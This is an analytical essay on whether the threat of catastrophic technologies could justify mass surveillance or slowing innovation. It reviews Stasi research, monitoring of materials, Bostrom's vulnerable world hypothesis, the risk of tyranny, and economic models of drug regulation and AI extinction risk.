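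Lichter and colleagues studied the effects of Stasi surveillance by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. Each district office had some freedom to decide how hard to recruit, so two neighbouring counties could have very different numbers of informers because they belonged to different districts. Comparing all places with many and few informers would have been less reliable, because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people were already poor or rebellious. In the more heavily watched counties along the borders, people trusted strangers and institutions less after reunification. Incomes and self-employment were also lower, unemployment was higher, and the differences lasted for many years.

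An earlier study by Marcus Jacob and Marcel Tyrell (2010) attributed about 7% of the gap in income per head between East and West Germany, and 26% of the gap in unemployment, to the density of informers. Its method did less to rule out other explanations, but the border comparison also finds economic damage, which gives the earlier result some support.

The border method still assumes that district officials who recruited more informers did not also govern worse in other ways. More importantly, the Stasi turned colleagues and friends into spies, blocked careers and sent people to prison, which a telephone database does not do. The study also compares heavier with lighter spying inside one police state, so it does not show what happens when a democracy stores records under judicial supervision. It is more relevant to the danger that a government becomes repressive after acquiring the means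 to watch everyone.

Surveillance may also increase open opposition. Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski (2022) used secret police files from communist Poland and found that communities with secret police officers had less sabotage but more protest. To separate cause from effect, they relied on the Catholic Church's assignment of priests who were secretly working for the police. Interviews and archives suggested that the spying made people angry enough to oppose the regime openly. A government trying to prevent attacks might count less sabotage as a success, but it would have to weigh that against the hostility the programme created, which Cole and Lobel also suspected in the American case.

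### Watching materials instead of people

Even a plotter who hides their intentions completely usually needs ingredients and equipment to make a weapon. *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?* (Leong, 2020) started an online debate about whether mass surveillance is necessary or tracking such materials would be enough. Leong argued, much as Nick Bostrom does in the case for total surveillance, that ever smaller groups will get access to superweapons. Leong suggested a surveillance system that would ignore everything except the largest threats. An information science student replied that governments would soon want to use it against lesser dangers, and that people would never believe it was ignoring them. The student preferred records of particular transactions, like those American gun dealers must keep, and proposed similar records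 for synthetic biology. Leong doubted that this would be enough once one person could kill tens of thousands.

In some cases, investigators have used records of materials to find people planning attacks, without reading everyone's correspondence. In 2011 an American chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious order for phenol, which can be used to make explosives. The buyer was Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas who had been collecting ingredients for a bomb. A court later sentenced him to life in prison.

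The method failed the same year, when Anders Breivik killed 77 people in July 2011. Norwegian customs officers had given the security service his name because of a small purchase from a Polish chemical supplier, but the service did not follow it up. Breivik also ran a farm, which gave him an innocent reason to buy fertiliser.

Drug enforcement provides a rare measurement of what happens when a supply is cut off. In 1995 the American authorities shut down two large suppliers of the ingredients for methamphetamine. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found in "The War on Drugs" (2009) that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20% and related hospital admissions dropped by half. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and most of the other effects disappeared within eighteen months, as producers found new sources. This is discouraging for a permanent ban on a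 drug, which thousands of people profit from making, but it may be less so for a ban on a weapon, because an isolated plotter has no established market to supply a substitute.

International inspectors have monitored nuclear material for decades by counting it, sealing it and taking samples. In 1992 their samples showed that North Korea had not told the truth about its plutonium. But before the Gulf War of 1991 they had missed a secret programme in Iraq, because they checked only declared material and much of the programme was at sites Iraq had not declared.

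Sewage monitoring intrudes even less, because one sample mixes the waste of thousands of households. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and the government offered extra vaccine doses to young children there without knowing who was infected. The Nucleic Acid Observatory in Shulman and Thornley's programme would extend this monitoring to unknown pathogens. The extended version is still mostly a proposal, and it could detect outbreaks only after they had begun.

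Monitoring materials is least promising when they are widely available. As the student in Leong's debate observed, an attacker can write a cyber weapon on any ordinary computer, so monitoring the equipment would mean monitoring almost everyone who owns a computer. Better defences against cyber weapons probably make more sense.

### Learning one fact and nothing else

Sometimes an inspector needs personal or secret data, but only to answer a single question. A sniffer dog at an airport can detect explosives in a suitcase without anybody seeing the owner's clothes or letters. In "Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency" (2020), Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues call arrangements that do this with data "structured transparency". Such a system hides the raw data, limits what the answer reveals, lets people verify both the data and the answer, and sets who may ask which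 questions.

In 2010 the FBI was looking for two men who had robbed rural banks in the American Southwest. It obtained lists of the telephones that had connected to towers near several of the banks, more than 150,000 numbers, and looked for one that had been near the banks at the times of the robberies. The search succeeded, but it also gave the FBI the whereabouts of many innocent people. Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum (2014) designed a protocol that would have avoided this. Several independent agencies each add a layer of encryption to every list, so that the same telephone number always becomes the same code. A computer compares the codes, and the agencies jointly decrypt only those that appear on all the lists, so the police learn only a handful of numbers. The researchers built a working prototype, which falls short of use by a police force.

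DNA screening has gone further. SecureDNA, a free service that Kevin Esvelt helped to found, checks orders against a list of dangerous sequences without letting either side read the other's data. The supplier's software cuts an order into short pieces and scrambles them. Several servers, each with part of a secret key, transform the pieces, and the system compares the result with a list of hazards transformed the same way. The supplier learns whether there is a match, but the people running the service don't learn what a company is developing, and a would-be attacker can't download the list. DNA suppliers already use it, so the method is practical, though no one knows whether it has stopped an attack.

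Similar cryptography has let employers in Boston calculate the pay gap between men and women across their companies without revealing their payrolls to one another. In 2016, physicists used harmless metal cubes to test a way for inspectors to confirm that two objects match without learning how either is built. The technique could one day help inspectors verify nuclear warheads, but no arms-control treaty relies on it yet.

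These methods make a well-designed search less intrusive, but they can't fix a poorly designed one. An encrypted search of 330 million people with a 0.1% false-alarm rate still flags 330,000 innocent people. The methods also don't limit what a search is used for. A protocol that finds the telephone present at three bank robberies can also find the telephones present at three demonstrations, unless a court or another independent key-holder can refuse.

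## Could a sufficiently dangerous technology justify watching everyone?

Officials who track ingredients and equipment can find a plotter only if the weapon needs something that most people never buy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if it did not. After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

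Szilard could hardly have kept that secret. If he had asked other physicists to stop publishing without saying why, few would have agreed, and explaining would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason. Confiscating all the glass and batteries would have taken years. Bostrom expects many cities would have been destroyed, and the survivors would have accepted informers, police raids and constant monitoring to protect the remaining cities.

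### The hypothesis, premise by premise

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

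Three features define that condition:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even a law that more than 99% of people support.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

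Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This threshold is well short of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose it because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent losses on that scale.

The case for watching everyone also requires that individuals can use the black ball and that no milder measure can stop them. Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and surveillance is the main answer to only one.

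| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the devastation | Would watching everyone help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | Individuals or small groups who want it | Yes |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | A few powerful states, each afraid of being second | Probably not, and it might make war more likely |
| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Millions of people and firms, each doing slight damage | Seldom necessary, since states can punish polluters afterwards |
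| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Nobody intends it | Hardly, since the people responsible think it is safe |

A technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a virus that kills billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

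The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, so people with something like the required motive exist. It is much harder to say whether the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom calls this an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the answer is no. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He imagines a planet covered in magnesium sand under a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and might learn only from advanced chemistry that one spark and a little oxygen could burn everything. The example shows that a civilisation could be vulnerable without suspecting it, but not that ours is.

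### Why halving the number of destroyers barely helps

A milder measure would be to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilisation, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". He estimates that halving this group would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how powerful the new weapon would be. He thinks a weapon that lets an average person kill at least a million people is about as likely to let them kill one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Devastating civilisation could therefore take one attacker, dozens or thousands. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one.

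Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable, which would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide. If the number of attackers needed for a catastrophe is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, and so on, the risk is proportional to the logarithm of the number of people willing to attack. Halving that number from 8,000 to 4,000 lowers its logarithm from 3.90 to 3.60, so the risk falls by about 8%.

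Bostrom doesn't apply this arithmetic to policing, but it applies there too, because surveillance also works by reducing the number of attackers who succeed.

| Share of the 8,000 stopped | Attackers left | Fall in the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 800 | 26% |
| 99% | 80 | 51% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 77% |

A police force that stopped nine out of ten attackers would be excellent by ordinary standards but would still leave three-quarters of the risk. This is why Bostrom asks for "extremely effective", not just better, policing. It also means that a system that misses some attackers could impose nearly the full burden on everyone's liberty for a small part of the benefit. This result depends on how little is known about the weapon. If it were clear that devastation required about 1,000 successful attacks, stopping 90% of the attackers would be enough.

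### Deterrence, secrecy and safer inventions first

Deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual, whose members would by definition act even if they were certain to be caught. Secrecy can delay the danger, but other scientists will eventually make the same discovery. Secrecy can also backfire, and scientists' debate over whether to publish certain bird flu experiments may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. Controls on materials can work for scarce ones like plutonium, but not for common ones like glass. Halting all technological development would require nearly ending invention everywhere, which Bostrom thinks would itself be an existential catastrophe.

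Bostrom is more hopeful about differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything they can, the order still matters, because a vaccine that exists before the virus is far more useful than one that arrives ten years later. He advises scientists not to work on enriching uranium with lasers, since slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for making bombs easier to build. He would put more effort into detecting outbreaks and hidden weapons programmes. Even a month's delay could matter if each month without a defence carries a serious risk.

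But the principle gives no lasting protection if the defence is much harder to build than the weapon, or if attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances. It also requires somebody to know which inventions are dangerous before they exist. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, doubt that anyone can, and ask why it should be easier to speed up some connected technologies and slow down others worldwide than to ban the worst ones. They point out that a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification seems to have curtailed research on weather modification.

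The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks better foresight is possible. Bostrom mostly treats invention as a random draw, but real technologies depend on one another, and researchers could map those dependencies to identify catastrophic technologies and avoid developing them. Planners in some industries already use simpler maps of this kind. A complete map would help regulators, but it would also be an excellent guide for an attacker, and Bostrom warns that assessing risks can create dangerous information.

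### Cameras for eight billion people

Bostrom describes one system that might work, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to an officer, who can question the wearer through the tag or send a police unit or a drone. Wearers may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymous clip, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten think it deserves attention. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else a government could use the system.

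Bostrom calculates that the whole world could be watched for less than 1% of its output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that comes to $1.1 trillion a year, about 28 times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's programme. Bostrom adds that at this price the tags would plausibly save money on balance by nearly eliminating many kinds of ordinary crime. The $140 is a hypothetical price, and he does not estimate what the tags would actually cost.

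Mistakes would be a bigger problem. A system that wrongly flagged 0.1% of people, like the detector in the previous section, would flag eight million innocent people each time it checked everyone. Bostrom thinks that once easily made nuclear bombs had destroyed a few major cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that ratio would put 800,000 innocent people in prison.

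The system would also have to cover every country. If one person with a virus could kill billions, a state that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others, however well it governed itself otherwise. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates. Universal surveillance would therefore need a power that can force states to take part, such as a world institution or a dominant superpower.

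### What Bostrom does and does not claim

Bostrom does not recommend building this system. He argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives governments a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Other reasons could outweigh it. He says that his paper contains "almost nothing" about the downsides and that readers should not infer that they are weak. He lists several without weighing them, including despots whom nobody can overthrow, majorities that impose their views on everyone, and people who become bland because everything they say is on record.

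His one stronger claim is that a *general* ability to survive Type-1 black balls would require real-time surveillance of everyone. For particular dangers he suggests much milder measures, such as vetting laboratory staff, checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers and having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA. He would start with these, but he thinks they cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

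### A tyranny that nobody can leave

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan treats lasting tyranny as a global catastrophe in its own right. He gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He particularly fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday will become the excuse for creating a world government. His estimate is admittedly guesswork, and he told readers of the blog Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

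Somewhat reassuringly, the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long, as Caplan noted in an earlier post on Econlib (2005). The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, a lasting regime would first need to control a large part of the world, by conquest or by capturing a great power or a world government. It would then have to eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home and social change.

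Those obstacles are much lower in a world that has fully acted on Bostrom's argument. Whoever captured the global authority would already control the world, and the tags would expose any resistance before it could organise. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people could not escape a bad world government by moving abroad. Past tyrannies also faced pressure from freer and more prosperous foreign rivals, which a world tyranny would not have. The short lives of earlier regimes are therefore weak evidence that a world tyranny would be short-lived.

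Bostrom's best reply is that a government that waits until cities are burning will build its surveillance system in a panic, with few safeguards, so a careful system built in calm times could lower the overall risk of tyranny. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a crisis, and that a system built in one would end in tyranny 30% of the time. Waiting then carries a 3% risk of tyranny, and even a calm project with a 4% risk would add only one percentage point. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the careful builders stay in charge.

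### Could surveillance create the people it is looking for?

Ćirković wants governments to reduce totalitarianism first. He suspects that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise many members of the apocalyptic residual, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, loses faith in humanity and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If he is right, creeping surveillance could start a vicious circle in which repression creates more would-be destroyers, who then justify more repression.

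A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and Ćirković calls for research to find out. Bostrom's logarithmic reasoning also weakens both halves of the proposal. If halving the residual cuts the risk by 8%, doubling it from 8,000 to 16,000 raises the risk by only about 8%. Ćirković answers that even a modest reduction buys time, and that some attacks probably need a minimum number of people working together, which would make the size of the residual matter more. Fighting totalitarianism is also worthwhile for other reasons. Ćirković concedes that in an unlucky world something like the panopticon might be necessary, so he and Bostrom disagree mostly about what to try first.

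### Free societies and their antidotes

Some defenders of open societies think safety alone is reason enough to reject surveillance. They argue that almost every dangerous technology has an antidote, such as cheap vaccines and good masks for engineered viruses, and that free people invent antidotes faster than a police state would. A world government would have reasons to hold back any invention that threatened its power, and would want the most destructive weapons for itself.

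Faster research does shorten the dangerous interval between a weapon and its antidote. If the antidote comes ten years after the weapon, and each year between carries a 5% chance of devastation, the total risk is 40%. If research of all kinds goes twice as fast, the interval shrinks to five years and the risk to 23%. But an antidote has to reach billions of people to protect them, while a weapon may need to work only once. If distribution takes another five years at either pace, the risks are 54% and 40%, so faster research still helps, but it reduces the risk by a smaller proportion. Faster research may also uncover black balls that slower research would not have reached for centuries.

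Bostrom could add that, by his definition, a weapon with a timely antidote was never a black ball. That is true, but it gives people who expect antidotes to arrive in time a reason to think the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. His argument for surveillance weakens as the hypothesis becomes less probable.

Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but doubts that surveillance on this scale would be worth the harm it would do. He suspects there are other solutions, though he does not say which is most promising. He also asks whether engineers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have now. He is encouraged that companies like Apple have done relatively little harm to individuals, even though Apple has more information about him than the Stasi had about most East Germans. But Apple has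 no police force or prisons, as Nielsen partly acknowledges, so its record is weak evidence of how a world government would behave with the same data.

### Who decides which risk to take?

Cremer and Kemp object to the way a small group of scholars frames these choices. They argue that research on existential risk relies heavily on a few uncommon beliefs, including that humanity should aim for a technologically advanced, "posthuman" future and that the number of happy future lives matters enormously. Most researchers in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. People with other values may weigh the same dangers differently. Cremer and Kemp argue that some will find the surveillance Bostrom describes "appealing and others appalling", and that nobody should assume the risk of an authoritarian takeover is acceptable before people with different moral views have debated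 it.

They also warn of response risk, the harm from reacting to a danger, which is close to the term N in the basic inequality. They call governments' habit of using threats to grab emergency powers the "Stomp Reflex". For example, fear of sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. They cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where the executive had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. Countries with such powers may differ in other ways that lead to more deaths, so this is suggestive at most.

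Public debate is the right way to decide how bad a tyranny would be compared with a pandemic, because that is a question of values. But debate cannot establish whether a black ball exists or whether the cameras would work. It is also unclear whose vote would count. If 150 countries approved the system and 40 refused, the majority would have to either coerce the others or accept a large gap in its protection.

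### When would watching everyone pay?

A simple calculation can put both catastrophes on the same scale. Let p be the chance of devastation over some period without the system, and e the share of that chance which the system removes. Let q be the chance of lasting tyranny that the system adds, and b how bad that tyranny would be compared with the devastation. Leaving aside the cost of the cameras and the everyday loss of privacy, the system pays only if

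p × e > q × b

If p is 10%, e is 50% and b is 0.8, the left side is 5%, so q must be below 5% ÷ 0.8, or 6.25%. This limit changes a great deal with the inputs.

| Case | p | e | b | Highest q at which the system pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 50% | 0.8 | 6.25% |
| The danger is ten times smaller | 1% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.6% |
| Police stop 90% of attackers instead of 99% | 10% | 26% | 0.8 | about 3% |
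| Tyranny is five times as bad as devastation | 10% | 50% | 5 | 1% |
| Devastation is almost certain | 90% | 50% | 0.8 | 56% |

The last row represents the world Bostrom's hypothesis describes, where a government could accept a very large risk of tyranny. The other rows show how quickly the case for watching everyone weakens for someone who only suspects that the hypothesis is true.

We at least have forecasts for p. Cremer and Kemp list published estimates for the coming century that range from one in six for an existential catastrophe to one in two for collapse or extinction, and they doubt that anybody can check them. These estimates cover every cause, including AI and nuclear war between states. The Metaculus figure of 7.6% for a deadly engineered pandemic by 2100 is closer to the probability we need. A guess of 10% is therefore defensible, but perhaps high, because a state or a careless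 laboratory could also cause such a pandemic.

No government has ever run such a system, so there is no direct evidence for the value of e. The record of real surveillance programmes gives little reason to expect one to stop 99% of attackers. If only half the danger comes from individuals, even that success rate would remove about a quarter of the total, and the limit for q would fall to roughly 3%.

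Caplan's 5% is the best-known figure that bears on q. Spread evenly over a thousand years, it amounts to about 0.5% a century. If p also covers a century, the system would have to raise the risk of lasting tyranny to nearly 7%, about 13 times Caplan's rate per century, before its expected harm outweighed its expected benefit in the starting case. An increase that large may be more plausible than it sounds, because Caplan was estimating the risk for the world as it is, and the system would supply much of what a lasting tyranny needs.

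People tend to overlook b, although it may matter most. Suppose devastation kills 1.2 billion people who each lose 40 years of life, or 48 billion years in total. A tyranny that made eight billion lives a fifth worse would do as much harm in 30 years, so a b of 0.8 corresponds to a tyranny of only 24 years. A tyranny that lasted a thousand years would have a b of about 33, and the limit for q would drop from 6.25% to 0.15%. If the devastation ended in extinction, b could be well below 1. The starting case therefore makes the system look better than it should, unless the danger is considerably worse than Bostrom's minimum of 15% dead.

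The calculation should also use only the danger that remains after milder measures. If screening DNA orders and vetting laboratory staff had already removed 30% of the danger at almost no risk of tyranny, p would be 7%, and the limit for q in the starting case would fall to about 4.4%.

### Building the cameras without switching them on

A government might avoid some of these costs by building the system but keeping it switched off. Bostrom considers this because there could be very little warning. A biology laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. A worldwide network of cameras would take many years to build, so it would have to exist before the discovery. He doubts that states would cooperate in time once the danger was obvious, since decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament.

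An idle surveillance system would spare people most of the daily intrusion, but the risk of tyranny would remain because a future ruler could switch it on. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that officials activate only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law scrupulously for years, but the cameras would be hard to dismantle and would still be there when a government wanted to misuse them. This worry is more serious because emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies.

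Keeping the system idle would also make it less effective. Engineers could not train or test it properly without watching people, and it would miss anyone who had finished preparing before it was switched on. If these problems halved e to 25%, the limit for q would fall by half, to about 3%. Building the system in advance and leaving it idle is therefore better than constant use only if it cuts the risk of tyranny, or the everyday burden, by more than it cuts the protection.

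Bostrom suggests structured transparency as a safeguard, with several independent bodies having to agree before the surveillance system can operate. This would make a takeover harder, but it would also slow the response. If the bodies took three days to agree and an attacker needed only two, the system would not prevent the attack.

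## How much innovation is worth giving up for safety?

Instead of watching everyone, a government can slow down the dangerous technology. This restricts far fewer people, but it also delays any benefits of the technology, and some people die waiting for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants the industry to slow down even though he believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years.

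About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly eight billion. If a new technology would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay means six million more deaths. A one-year delay would save that many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 6 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points. For a technology that would prevent half of all deaths, the break-even reduction is 0.375 points. Both thresholds are low, and counting future generations would lower them further. But a delay of any length fails this test if it doesn't make the technology safer.

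### The 1962 drug amendments

Economists have studied the harm from delaying innovation most closely in medicine. Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly outside the United States. American manufacturers already had to show that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it if the government did not object in time. In 1962 Congress also required proof that a new drug worked, and made companies wait for formal approval.

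Sam Peltzman estimated the effect in "An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation" (1973). The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the amendments to about 16 a year afterwards. His statistical model, based on the size of the market for medicines, predicted that the earlier rate would have continued without the amendments, so he attributed the whole fall to them. He counted the money that patients no longer wasted on useless drugs as a benefit, but it was small, and he estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

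Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) therefore used Britain as a comparison, because it did not require proof of effectiveness until the 1970s. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. On that evidence, the 1962 amendments roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, which is a heavy burden but explains only part of the decline.

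Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins (1975) objected to the way Peltzman inferred the value of drugs from their sales. If doctors cannot tell which drugs work, a useless drug may keep selling well, and the method will understate the law's benefits. Counting new drugs also gives a minor variation on an existing drug the same weight as a cure.

The American delay over the heart drug practolol led to some deaths but spared other patients serious injury. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated in the 1970s that the drug could save about 10,000 American lives a year if the government allowed it, as Britain did. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use in Britain.

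A later reform suggests that some of the waiting was unnecessary. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the government hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from the faster reviews and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that later proved unsafe. The extra staff shortened the delay without lowering the standard of proof. A proportionality test is meant to identify milder alternatives of this kind.

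These studies show that the innovation cost I in the basic inequality can be large. They provide much less evidence about the benefit of caution when an error is irreversible, as extinction would be. A regulator can at least withdraw a dangerous pill, although too late for some patients.

### Growth against a chance of extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, asks how much risk of extinction faster growth would justify. Suppose AI makes consumption grow at a rate g, but each year of using it carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, the chance of survival is e^(−δT) and each survivor consumes c = c₀e^(gT). Society chooses T to maximise

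e^(−δT) × u(c)

where u(c) measures how good a year of life is at consumption c, and death counts as zero. Another year of AI reduces the first factor by a proportion δ. It raises the second by a proportion g × c × u′(c) ÷ u(c), where u′(c) is the value of one extra unit of consumption. Continuing is therefore worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) < g, where v(c) = u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c))

The term v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones derives it from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that makes a year of life worth $250,000, or about six times the $40,000 an average American consumes annually. If AI raises growth to 10% a year and the annual risk is 1%, the expected loss from another year is 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should continue. At a risk of 2%, the loss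 is 12%, so society should stop at once. Jones chose both risks for illustration, and nobody knows the real one, though the decision depends heavily on it.

With a 1% risk, society should stop when v(c), the value of life relative to consumption, reaches 10. This value rises as people grow richer, at a rate that depends on η, the measure of how fast extra consumption loses its value.

| η | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Total chance of extinction |
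|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The parameter η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If η is 1, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, so people keep accepting catastrophic risk for decades in exchange for growth. If η is 2, there is a limit to how good life can get. On Jones's scale, a year of life today scores 6, and a year with infinite consumption scores only 7.

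Poorer people have more to gain from innovation. With η at 2, v(c) is only 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much as the average American, so that person should accept the 2% annual risk that the average American should refuse. A government in a rich country could therefore choose a slowdown that is proportionate for its own citizens but excessive for people in poorer countries.

Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble at the start. If AI does not kill everyone, it either raises growth from 2% to 10% or delivers infinite consumption immediately. It may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

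| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Unless relative risk aversion (η) is close to 1, longer lives matter far more than greater wealth. Their value isn't limited by the ceiling on utility from consumption, because a second century of life is worth nearly as much as the first, apart from discounting. In the model, halving the death rate raises the value of the future by about a third, even if higher consumption adds nothing. A 25% chance of losing everything would cancel that gain.

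If people discount the future less, they accept less risk for wealth alone but far more for longer lives. In one of Jones's examples, the highest acceptable risk rises above 90%. In this calculation, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and Jones notes that their view could justify more caution.

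The 29% figure applies to a choice between using AI now and never using it. A society that would accept that risk should still wait a year if doing so lowers the risk enough. Under Jones's formulas, with η at 2 and doubled lifespans, waiting a year breaks even if it lowers the risk from 10% to about 9.5%. If AI brings growth but not longer lives, a fall from 3% to about 2.9% is enough.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

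Spending money on safety can reduce the risk without delaying the technology. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year.

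How much to spend on safety depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In the main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would eliminate half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time puts the best annual share between 5.9%, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5%, if the next generation counts as well.

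Jones also ran ten million simulations, varying the risk between 0% and 2% and the other main inputs over wide ranges. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of output a year. Spending at least 1% was best in about two-thirds of the simulations, while spending nothing was best in a third, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In the main example, the best amount falls to zero if the spending is five times less effective.

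One per cent of American output is roughly $290 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley proposed spending at most $10 billion on AI over a decade. Jones's case for spending far more depends on a guess about what the money would achieve, and nobody has tried spending on that scale. There may not be enough researchers or useful experiments to spend it on.

### Going slowly in order to learn

Delaying a technology can be useful even if nobody works on safety, because people may find out how dangerous it is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can switch one by one to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt it once the immediate gain in output exceeds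 the expected loss from getting stuck with it.

In their numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. By Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The example also assumes that half the adopters cannot switch back and that a disaster costs between one and five times an industry's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8.

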